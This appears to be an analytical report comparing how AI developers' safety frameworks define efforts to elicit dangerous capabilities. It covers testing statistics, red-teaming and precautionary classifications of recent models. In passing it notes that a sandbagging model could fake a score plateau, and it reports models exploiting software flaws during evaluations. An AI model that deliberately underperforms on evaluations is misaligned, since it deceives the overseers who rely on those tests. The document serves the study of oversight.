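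*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that expert best-of-*n* underestimated the model's success rate on every task tried. The method gives too little weight to steps where several suggestions would have worked. If four of the ten suggestions at a step would have worked, the model's real chance at that step was four in ten, but the method counts it as one in ten. Over three such steps, a true success rate of 6.4 percent becomes an estimate of 0.1 percent.

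This bias can make a model wrongly appear to be below the threshold, so testers shouldn't use the probability to clear a model. The method is more useful for finding where a model gets stuck. If the model needs help at only one step, a small improvement in training or scaffolding could let it complete that step unaided. Google DeepMind's current framework does not mention the method.

### Expert red-teaming

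An expert raises a score by asking better questions and following up promising answers, which an automated test can't do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compares novices solving biology problems with access to leading models against novices with only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were failing to get the best from the models or were overruling good answers. A study that measured only assisted novices would have underrated the models themselves. That measurement is right for a threshold about novices, but not for one about experts.

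Expert red-teaming is an optional part of OpenAI's Deep Dives, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework similarly counts it as additional evidence. xAI says its evaluations may include it. Amazon used expert red-teaming to assess its Nova Premier model in 2025, although its elicitation clause doesn't name the technique. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments, but reading results is a different task from trying to improve them.

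Anthropic promises more for its safeguards than for its capability tests. Once a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the company plans to have an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. An outsider could understand this demanding standard and, with the right data, check it. Version 3.4 of the framework contains no similar promise for capability tests, such as that Anthropic's staff can get more out of a model than outside specialists can.

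### The same model under each framework

This section tests the invented model from the table above under every framework. With the developer's usual scaffold, the model has a 5 percent chance of breaking in on each attempt. A better scaffold, published by a university group, raises that to 12 percent. The attacker is a ransomware gang that can make twenty attempts and will know when it has broken in. The developer wants an alarm if the gang's chance of breaking in at least once over those attempts reaches 50 percent. With the published scaffold that chance is 92 percent, so the alarm should go off.

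The next table gives the lowest score that a tester could report without skipping a step the framework spells out. The scores are based on the assumptions that the tester has removed refusals and that fine-tuning makes no difference.

| Text | Must the tester use the better scaffold? | Attempts the tester must count | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | 1 | 5% |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | 1 | 12% |
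| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Only if "appropriate" | 1 | 5% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | No, if the tester fine-tunes instead | 20, by extrapolation | 64% |
| Meta, external release | Yes | 10 | 72% |
| Meta, internal use only | No | 10 | 40% |
| Amazon, G42, xAI | No | 1 | 5% |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 20, to match the attacker | 92% |

Only Microsoft's framework, Meta's (for an external release) and the EU Code would oblige the tester to find the danger. Microsoft's would do so even with the poor scaffold, because its testers should extrapolate from their own resources to the attacker's. That result depends on Microsoft's threat model including a gang with twenty attempts, and on the model advancing from the benchmark screen to the deeper assessment.

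A tester who reports a 12 percent success rate on single attempts under OpenAI's framework has used the best scaffold, the top settings and a version that doesn't refuse, which are all the measures OpenAI lists for a model on its own servers. A careful reviewer on the Safety Advisory Group could still reject the finding, because the tests are meant to approximate "the full capability" that the adversary could extract, and a gang that can try twenty times can extract more than one attempt reveals. The weak point is the indicative threshold. If OpenAI has set it at a 50 percent success rate on single attempts, 12 percent looks comfortably safe, and the framework doesn't require testers to work out the success rate over twenty attempts.

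OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This would be sensible for a test of a necessary skill, since a model without the skill couldn't be dangerous. It is backwards for the invented model, because a low score on single attempts rules out very little, while one complete break-in is good evidence that the model is dangerous.

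Google DeepMind's "appropriate" inference compute should include the gang's twenty attempts if one of the threat scenarios describes such a gang, but the tester only has to "seek" this. Once the assessment puts a model below every level, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model "should not possess" the necessary capabilities. Google DeepMind would therefore accept the risk on the basis of the mistaken 5 percent, unless other evidence raised doubts.

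Without a limit on refusals, the result could be even worse. If the tested version refused half of the attempts, its success rate with the usual scaffold would fall to 2.5 percent, and a tester would need 28 attempts to reach the alarm level. Microsoft's extrapolation would then also fail to reach that level, because twenty attempts at 2.5 percent give only about a 40 percent chance of success.

Anthropic's current policy lets the tester report 5 percent, though employees or an outside reviewer could object after reading the Risk Report. Version 2.2 of the policy would have been harder to satisfy, because a 64 percent chance for the gang would have contradicted what the company had to show.

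Amazon's "outer bounds" clearly cover both the better scaffold and the extra attempts, although its clause names neither. At G42, the tester might not need to run the exercise at all. If another company has cleared a model that succeeds in 6 percent of single attempts on a similar benchmark, G42 can presume that its own model, at 5 percent, is safe too. But the cleared model would itself exceed the alarm level with 12 attempts.

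Under xAI's framework, a reviewer could object to the method, but the framework does not require the tester to change it. Under Magic's, a low benchmark score could delay serious testing. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability threshold against which to judge the result.

Meta's published pass marks differ from the invented alarm level, so the model's rating would depend on which stage of Meta's tests the network belonged to. If the network were one of the simple challenges in the first stage, the mark would be 75 percent within ten attempts. The model, at 72 percent, would just miss it, and Meta would rate its cyber risk moderate or lower. If the network belonged to the second stage, a single undetected break-in within ten attempts would count as high risk. The model would then have a 72 percent chance of being rated high risk and a 28 percent chance of avoiding that rating by luck.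 With the poorer scaffold, it would avoid the rating 60 percent of the time.

Most of the companies in the table have also signed the EU Code, which requires them to match the gang's ability to elicit capabilities. The same team could report 5 or 12 percent under the company's voluntary policy and 92 percent to the AI Office. Both reports would describe the same model accurately and would differ only in the scaffold and the number of attempts.

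## How much effort counts as enough

A list of techniques doesn't specify when testers should stop, since a team could spend either an afternoon or four months eliciting a model's capabilities with a scaffold, a command line and ten attempts. Developers set the amount of effort in a few short phrases.

| Phrase | Text | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The developer's own judgement |
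| "significant effort" | Anthropic, version 3.4 | An input of no stated size |
| "realistic attackers" | Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | An attacker's resources |
| "concerted efforts" | Microsoft, 2026 | An attacker's resources, by extrapolation |
| "best presently-available scaffolds" | OpenAI, version 2 | The state of the art, within an attacker standard |
| "state-of-the-art" elicitation | EU Code of Practice | The state of the art, and at least an attacker's abilities |
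| "maximal" evaluations | Amazon | The limit of the model |

The phrase "reasonable effort" does not appear in any of the seven elicitation clauses that METR collected, or in the passages on testing that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted since. Commentators use it as shorthand for this group of standards. The closest wording is Microsoft's, which requires its executives to look for a "good faith attempt".

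Anthropic doesn't define "significant effort" in its policy, though it defines some comparable terms there. "Competitive costs" means within a factor of five, and if AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold scale-up in a year, double that rate means an 81-fold scale-up in a year. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic also promises "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard, but says it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources" and is therefore answerable for the amount, but the policy doesn't specify what that amount is.

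Current and earlier frameworks have used five kinds of effort standard: a fixed input, a match to an attacker's resources, a match to the state of the art, a stopping rule and a safety buffer. The British government has advised that risk thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model has met them (quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo's 2025 proposal for more detailed frameworks). A useful way to test an effort standard, similarly, is to ask what observers would need to see before they agreed that a developer had done too little.

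### A fixed input

A fixed input is the easiest standard to check. Anthropic's 1 percent rule used one, and a developer could also promise $1 million, 20 business days or 200 hours of specialists' time. An outsider with the computing logs, invoices or timesheets could show a breach without judging the quality of the work.

But testers can also spend the full amount and learn very little. Suppose a developer promises $1 million of elicitation, and its team spends $950,000 of it on 9,500 runs in a scaffold that cuts off the end of the task instructions. The team has kept the promise, but a colleague who read transcripts for an afternoon might have found the defect and doubled the score.

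A fixed amount of computation also becomes cheaper over time. If the price halves every year, computation that would have cost an attacker $1 million costs $250,000 two years later. Many more criminal groups could then afford to match a test that was once beyond the means of most of them.

### Matching an attacker

To show that a developer had breached an attacker standard, an outsider would need to know which attackers the developer had in mind and what resources its testers had. If the threat model described five people with six months and $200,000, and the developer used two testers with three weeks and $20,000, it would need to extrapolate convincingly from their results to what the attackers could achieve. OpenAI and Microsoft publish no such figures, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

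Whether an elicitation effort counts as enough can depend on which attacker the developer assumes. A hundred hours of specialist work probably exceeds what a lone fraudster could do, but a state agency with fifty specialists can match it in two hours.

The standard is also usually defined in terms of a single attacker, whereas a popular model will have many. Suppose three hundred groups try to get hacking help from a model, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a prompt that works. A testing team that matches one of these groups also has a 1 percent chance, but the chance that at least one of the three hundred groups succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the groups keep their methods to themselves, about three of them will have a working prompt. If one of them posts it on a forum, all three hundred will have it. Where attackers share methods, testers therefore have to match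 the groups' combined effort rather than the effort of an average group.

Attackers can also gain an advantage over testers as time passes. Anthropic once informally estimated that improvements made after training are equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. At that rate, if a testing team's methods match an attacker's on the day of the test, the attacker's methods eighteen months later will be about 5.2 times as good by this measure. If the model's weights are published, that gap can keep growing for as long as people use the model.

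### Matching the state of the art

A tester can meet a state-of-the-art standard without deciding who the attacker is. To show that a developer breached the standard, an outsider needs a better method that existed when the developer ran its test, and access to the same model to try it on. A university group with paid access can do some of this without seeing the developer's files. If the group's scaffold was public at the time of the test and solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises where the developer reported 40, the developer would need to explain the gap. For the most dangerous tasks, the group would need either a version of the model without refusals or harmless tasks of the same kind.

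This standard works for hacking because researchers publish their scaffolds and compare them on public exercises. But responsible researchers don't publish the best ways to get a model to help with a nerve agent, so the best method an assessor knows of may be the developer's own. In that case, the developer meets the standard by doing what it already does.

A test can also miss a capability because no one has yet discovered the technique that would elicit it. Before researchers discovered that models often do better when they write out their reasoning, a test could have used every known technique and still missed a large gain. METR's draft framework (2025) allows for this by adding safety margins. It also calls for scientific standards of reproducibility, which would help outsiders find out what the testers did.

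### Stopping when the gains level off

None of the clauses METR collected requires testers to continue until scores stop rising. Meta's 2026 framework has a limited rule of this kind for its token budget, which can increase until more tokens no longer help. Amazon's "maximal" evaluations imply a broader rule, because if a team's last improvement added five points, the team has no reason to think it has reached the maximum.

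An explicit rule might be that testers stop once three different changes to the set-up have together added less than two points to the score. To check compliance, an outsider would need a dated log of every change and the score after it. Scores still climbing at the end would show that testers had stopped too early.

Such a log would also help readers to estimate what the testers left undone. Suppose the score rises from 20 percent to 36, then to 44, then to 48. Each gain is half the one before. If the last gain is *g* and each further gain is a fraction *r* of the previous one, the gains still to come add up to

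*g* × *r* / (1 − *r*).

With *g* at 4 points and *r* at one half, the remaining gain is another 4 points, which would raise the score from 48 to 52. If the model becomes dangerous at 50, a team that stops at 48 and reports it as safe has stopped too early. If *r* were 0.8, the remaining gain would be 16 points. On a set of fifty tasks, however, a 4-point gain is only two tasks and could easily be luck, so testers need a larger set before relying on such a forecast.

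A flat curve can mislead even when the measurement is good. A team may spend weeks rewriting prompts while the score stays at 52 percent, then see it jump to 70 percent when someone gives the model a file for notes. The rule of stopping at a plateau detects when testers have run out of ideas, which happens sooner with a less imaginative team. A model that deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging, would also produce a convincing plateau.

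### Leaving a safety buffer

A developer that uses a safety buffer accepts that its elicitation will fall somewhat short of a model's full capabilities, and sets its alerts to trigger early to compensate. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way, the EU Code requires a margin, and OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its Frontier Governance Framework.

If a model crosses the alarm level and the developer does nothing, an outsider can use the score, the alarm level and a record of the response to show a breach. Showing that the buffer was too small is harder, because the outsider also needs the dangerous level and a later result from better elicitation, which may arrive months after the model goes on sale.

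Frameworks often don't define the dangerous level as a test score. In a comparison of the frameworks in force in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI defined their thresholds mainly in words, with no clear link to specific tests. If a threshold is a description such as "meaningful help to a novice", nobody can measure the distance between it and an alarm set at 60 percent on a biology exam, or check whether that distance is large enough.

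Long tasks also make buffers less reliable. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 88 percent of the time completes the attack in 0.88^10, or about 28 percent, of its attempts. An ordinary scaffold improvement that catches half of the model's mistakes raises its success to 94 percent on each step and about 54 percent on the whole attack. If the alarm is at 30 percent and the dangerous level at 50, a seemingly generous gap, that one improvement takes the model from below the alarm to above the dangerous level.

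### What thirty failures prove

When a reviewer doubts a reassuring result, the cheapest response is to run the same test again many times. In the best-of-*n* formula, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that *n* straight failures leave open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after thirty failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 10 percent. An attacker may also try more than once, so the last column of the table applies the highest possible rate to a gang that makes twenty attempts.

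| Failures without a success | Highest success rate left open | Gang's chance in twenty attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a model that would let this gang get in 86 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the gang's chance of getting in is below one half, testers need 87 failures in a row, a little over four for each attempt the gang can make.

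These limits apply only to the set-up that the testers used. Even if a model fails a thousand times in a defective scaffold, an attacker with a working one might succeed three times in ten.

Testers with a fixed number of runs often learn more by varying the set-up. Suppose each new set-up has a one-in-ten chance of letting the model succeed in 30 percent of attempts, and that in all the others the model always fails. A team that uses all 300 of its runs on one set-up has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success. The chance rises to 65 percent with 30 runs in each of ten set-ups, and to 95 percent with 10 runs in each of thirty. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one team's set-ups tend to share the same blind spots. Designing thirty set-ups also takes far more work than rerunning one, and a framework that specified only the number of attempts would give testers no reason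 to do that work.

### Whether the wording should be more precise

Developers have some good reasons to keep their wording general. When Anthropic dropped its numbers in 2024, it argued that specific methods go out of date quickly, that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. Its later difficulty in defining a threshold for automated AI research gives this argument some support. Anthropic revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A fixed list of elicitation techniques would probably have needed at least as many revisions. Google DeepMind also says that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

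A developer can also satisfy a precise rule without achieving its purpose. xAI's 2025 framework had exact thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that they were not tied to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Similarly, a developer could easily follow a rule of "ten attempts per task" using a scaffold that never worked.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a more systematic way to judge the wording, with grades from A to F on seven criteria and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. None of the indicators deals specifically with elicitation, but several apply to it. One is whether the science needed to meet a commitment exists yet. Anthropic's sixfold buffer did badly by that measure, since nobody knew how to predict the buffer. That supports developers who avoid numbers they can't honestly promise to meet.

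The rubric's criteria also include whether the commitments are precise and whether the description is complete enough for a third party to implement the framework independently. General wording does poorly on both. Two teams applying OpenAI's clause to the same model would at least both remove refusals and choose the highest settings. If their instructions said only "appropriate" or "significant effort", one team might work for two days and the other for two months without either misreading them. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that even OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests.

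The developer also decides whether it has met its own standard. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objects that AI companies report mainly to their own internal bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The paper cites the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although Google had committed to reporting its models' capabilities publicly. Outsiders could see that the model card was missing, but they would have had no such way to notice an inappropriate scaffold. A year later, frontierrisk still found the new governance section in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework thin.

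Vague promises are also easier to reinterpret. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording. He thinks replacing the old policy broke promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic could rewrite the old policy despite its precise wording, but that wording let readers see which promises had been dropped.

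Defenders of general wording can answer that vagueness does little harm when someone other than the developer judges compliance. On this view, a requirement of "significant effort" calls for an independent reviewer rather than a longer list of techniques. Courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care" to doctors and drivers without a complete list of what it involves. This works because doctors and drivers don't decide their own cases and earlier judgments give the phrase a meaning. Anthropic accepts that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

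Such reviewers mostly don't exist yet. Anthropic writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the external reviews it wants, and it treats these reviews as an experiment. Under the rubric, independent experts, preferably more than twenty, would give their opinions, or auditors would look at confidential material. But the rubric uses general words, such as "adequate" for safety margins, and by its own account graders may reach inconsistent scores. Nobody has yet ruled publicly on whether a particular scaffold was good enough, so reviewers would lack the many decided cases that courts had to work from.

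Supporters of precise rules can also answer the objection that rules go out of date too quickly. Anthropic amended its policy four times in the four and a half months after it published version 3.0. A company that can do that can also keep a page of minimum techniques up to date. A minimum doesn't have to replace testers' judgment either. A framework could require ten attempts, a version of the model without refusals and the best public scaffold, along with anything else a realistic attacker would use. Testers who used the listed techniques but ignored an obvious defect would still violate that broader requirement.

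Pistillo proposes two ways to make frameworks more detailed, neither written with elicitation in mind. The first is to replace broad capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. For example, a model cannot take over a network if it cannot find out which machines are on it. A smaller skill should be easier for testers to elicit than a complete attack, and using it to trigger safeguards provides a safety buffer. Whether a model showed the skill would still depend on how well testers had tried to elicit it.

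The other change is to require safety cases at several points, such as before further development, internal use and release. If the evidence didn't give enough confidence, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. This change could do more for elicitation, because a developer that argues its model can't carry out an attack would have to defend the claim that its testers tried hard enough. Pistillo acknowledges that safety cases were still only sketches when he wrote in early 2025.

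He also sets out the main objection to a standard list. Capabilities change quickly, experts may never agree on the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. At Anthropic's estimated rate of improvement, elicitation and related methods would improve by a factor of 27 in that time. He proposes starting with whatever companies can already agree on in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and letting formal standards organisations take over later, as happened with a standard for the energy efficiency of servers. This approach is plausible for a list of skills, which may stay relevant for years, but less so for a list of scaffolds.

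Bank stress tests suggest a better way to divide decisions between regulators and developers. Ayobami writes that banks designed their own test scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to calculate the effects. Ayobami uses this example to argue for common risk thresholds, but it applies at least as well to elicitation. A regulator could specify the attacker, say five people with $200,000 and six months who share what they learn with others, and let the developer choose the scaffolds and prompts. The rules could then stay general about methods, which date quickly, while preventing the developer from choosing a conveniently weak attacker. If an inspector found that the testers had used a tenth of the stated resources and had not extrapolated to cover the rest, the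 inspector would have grounds to reject the finding without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

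## What developers do when tests cannot rule a capability out

When tests leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can apply the safeguards for that threshold without settling the question, a practice called precautionary classification. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI has since done so for biology and cybersecurity capabilities.

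The practice reverses the burden of proof. In the notation introduced earlier, *E* is the testers' score, *G* is the most that better elicitation could add, and *T* is the dangerous score. To release a model with only ordinary protections, a developer needs good evidence that *E* + *G* is less than *T*. To apply the safeguards, it only needs to doubt this. G42 instead presumes that its model is safe if it trails a rival model that has been cleared.

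Precaution also makes the amount of elicitation matter less, as long as the safeguards are cheap. Let *q* be the probability, given the test results, that the model is over the threshold. Let *L* be the expected harm from releasing such a model unprotected, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth applying when

*q* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 2, in the same units. The safeguards are worth applying if *q* exceeds 2 percent. If testers can say only that *q* lies between 10 and 40 percent, another month of elicitation might narrow the range but probably wouldn't change the decision. If *C* is 25 instead, the cutoff is 25 percent, which falls inside that range, and the extra month could settle whether the developer applies the safeguards.

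Testers still have to elicit enough of the model's real ability to suspect that it might be dangerous. A dangerous model tested with a poor scaffold may score so low that nobody considers taking precautions.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the ASL-3 protections to any model that it had "not yet determined" to be far enough below the lower of its two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

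In the Claude 4 system card, which reports the models' tests, Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a low score rules out a capability, and rule-in tests, where a high score confirms it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a high score could leave open whether the model had the capability.

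In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. That was below the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. But both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, and a score of 70 percent in the assisted group would have reached the limit. Anthropic decided the result was too close to rule out ASL-3.

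Other evidence was also mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent counted towards ruling the capability out, and one above 80 percent counted towards confirming it. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other, with five attempts at each. Outside experts found that it raised the risk in parts of the process but still made critical errors. The testers gave the model tools, let it reason at length, and revised their prompts after studying its failures. They also tested helpful-only versions. On one virology task, the final, safety-trained model scored higher than the helpful-only version, so testing only the helpful-only version would have understated the model's ability.

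Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the ASL-3 standard for its new model. It therefore released the model with stronger security for the weights and with classifiers, which are separate models that watch the conversation and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic had started preparing these protections after its previous model, and expected the classifiers to add only "moderate compute overhead". It could remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

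Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from its tests. Doubts about the tests weaken a precautionary decision less than they weaken a finding that a model is below the threshold, because a poor test is a reason for caution.

Anthropic was less cautious with Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested alongside Opus 4 and cleared for the weaker ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rules called for additional evaluation. In the planning trial it increased scores by 1.7 times, but the testers used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. This shortcoming weakened the finding that allowed Sonnet 4's release, though it would hardly have mattered for Opus 4.

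### ChatGPT agent in biology and chemistry, July 2025

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it does not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but has "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

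OpenAI argued mainly that small gains add up. Its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and although each recent improvement looked minor, together they could carry a model over the threshold. Without this reasoning, a developer that compares each model only with the last one could easily clear a model that is well over the threshold, because each may look much like its predecessor.

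SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. During two other tests, however, the product apparently changed. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches, and scored below o3. Those scores would have given almost no support to a finding that the agent was below the threshold. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, so the fault did not affect the classification.

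OpenAI also had seven specialists each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They thought that it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The High threshold concerns novices, and the evidence about them was weaker, which helps explain why OpenAI didn't claim that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

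OpenAI used nearly the same wording for its GPT-5 reasoning model the following month. By February 2026, it was treating its recent models as High in biology by default, as a precaution.

Outsiders then need to know whether the safeguards are in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about the launch, notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had implemented its High security controls. It argues that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the controls are in place.

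### GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, February 2026

A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published two months before the launch, said the company was already planning "as though each new model could reach" this level. Its models' success rate on hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months.

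OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds" on three tests: professional hacking challenges, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so it can rule High out for a model that fails any of them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had the capability, so it treated the model as High.

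OpenAI was more thorough here than its framework's elicitation clause requires. On the hacking challenges, it measured success within twelve attempts. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which keeps refusals from hiding a capability. For example, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer to 30 percent of the questions in one biology test, and under this rule it would get credit for all of those questions.

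Requiring a model to pass all three tests makes weak elicitation more dangerous, though. Suppose a model really is High, and the testers' set-up gives it a 90 percent chance of passing each test, independently. It would pass all three only 73 percent of the time, so the testers would wrongly rule High out in more than a quarter of cases.

Small differences in test scores can also decide the outcome. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with the web-application test, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and its successor 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be luck. If this test made the difference, the decision to keep the earlier model below High rested on very weak evidence.

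OpenAI expected that treating the model as High would affect a very small share of traffic. According to the company's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's public statements were less careful than the system card. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's post said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

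### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level, August to September 2026

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It came to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

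OpenAI still responded to this doubt by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. These precautions were more burdensome than those in the earlier cases because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

On 1 September, after 25 days of doubt, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the material in training. So it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out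 of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and on a hardened operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI based its finding on these successes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September. OpenAI first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

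Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards work, which raises the problem of elicitation again. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the jailbreaks the testers tried, and a determined attacker may find others, just as an attacker may find a better scaffold than the one used in capability tests.

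### The ambiguity Anthropic met

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. In biology, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

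A developer that cannot rule out a capability can take precautions with its own model, but this does not solve the problem for other developers' models. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can justify a moderately expensive classifier by saying that it cannot rule out a danger, but it is much harder to justify a law that binds its competitors on the same grounds.

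### The next threshold, where the safeguards are costly or missing

Every precautionary classification below the top level leaves a higher threshold that the developer still has to rule out.

| Model | Level applied | State of the safeguards | Next level to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | In preparation since the previous model | ASL-4, with safeguards largely undefined |
| ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Preparations announced in June 2025 | Critical, biology |
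| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | In preparation by December 2025 | Critical, cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Strengthened in August 2026, with delays | None |

When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic reported that the model could not consistently complete computational biology tasks "despite extensive elicitation with bio-specific tools", and that expert red-teaming suggested it was unlikely to help specialists much with new threats. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from ASL-4, but described its work on that threat as preliminary. If it had been unable to rule out ASL-4, its policy would have required safeguards that it had mostly not yet defined.

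More recently, in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording of ASL-4, that admission would have made the judgment hard to defend. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect a month later, a model instead crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one.

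A model can therefore help such a team a great deal and still fall below the threshold. No quick test can measure whether the model replaces a rare specialist, so a developer that denies reaching the threshold has to rely heavily on the judgement of experts who have worked with the model. That judgement also depends on elicitation. If a few red-teamers cannot get a complete weapon design out of a model in several days, that shows little about what a team with millions of dollars and a year to spend could get from it. To make a convincing denial, the developer would have to report how long the experts worked, what tools they had, and how they extrapolated from their results to what such a team could achieve.

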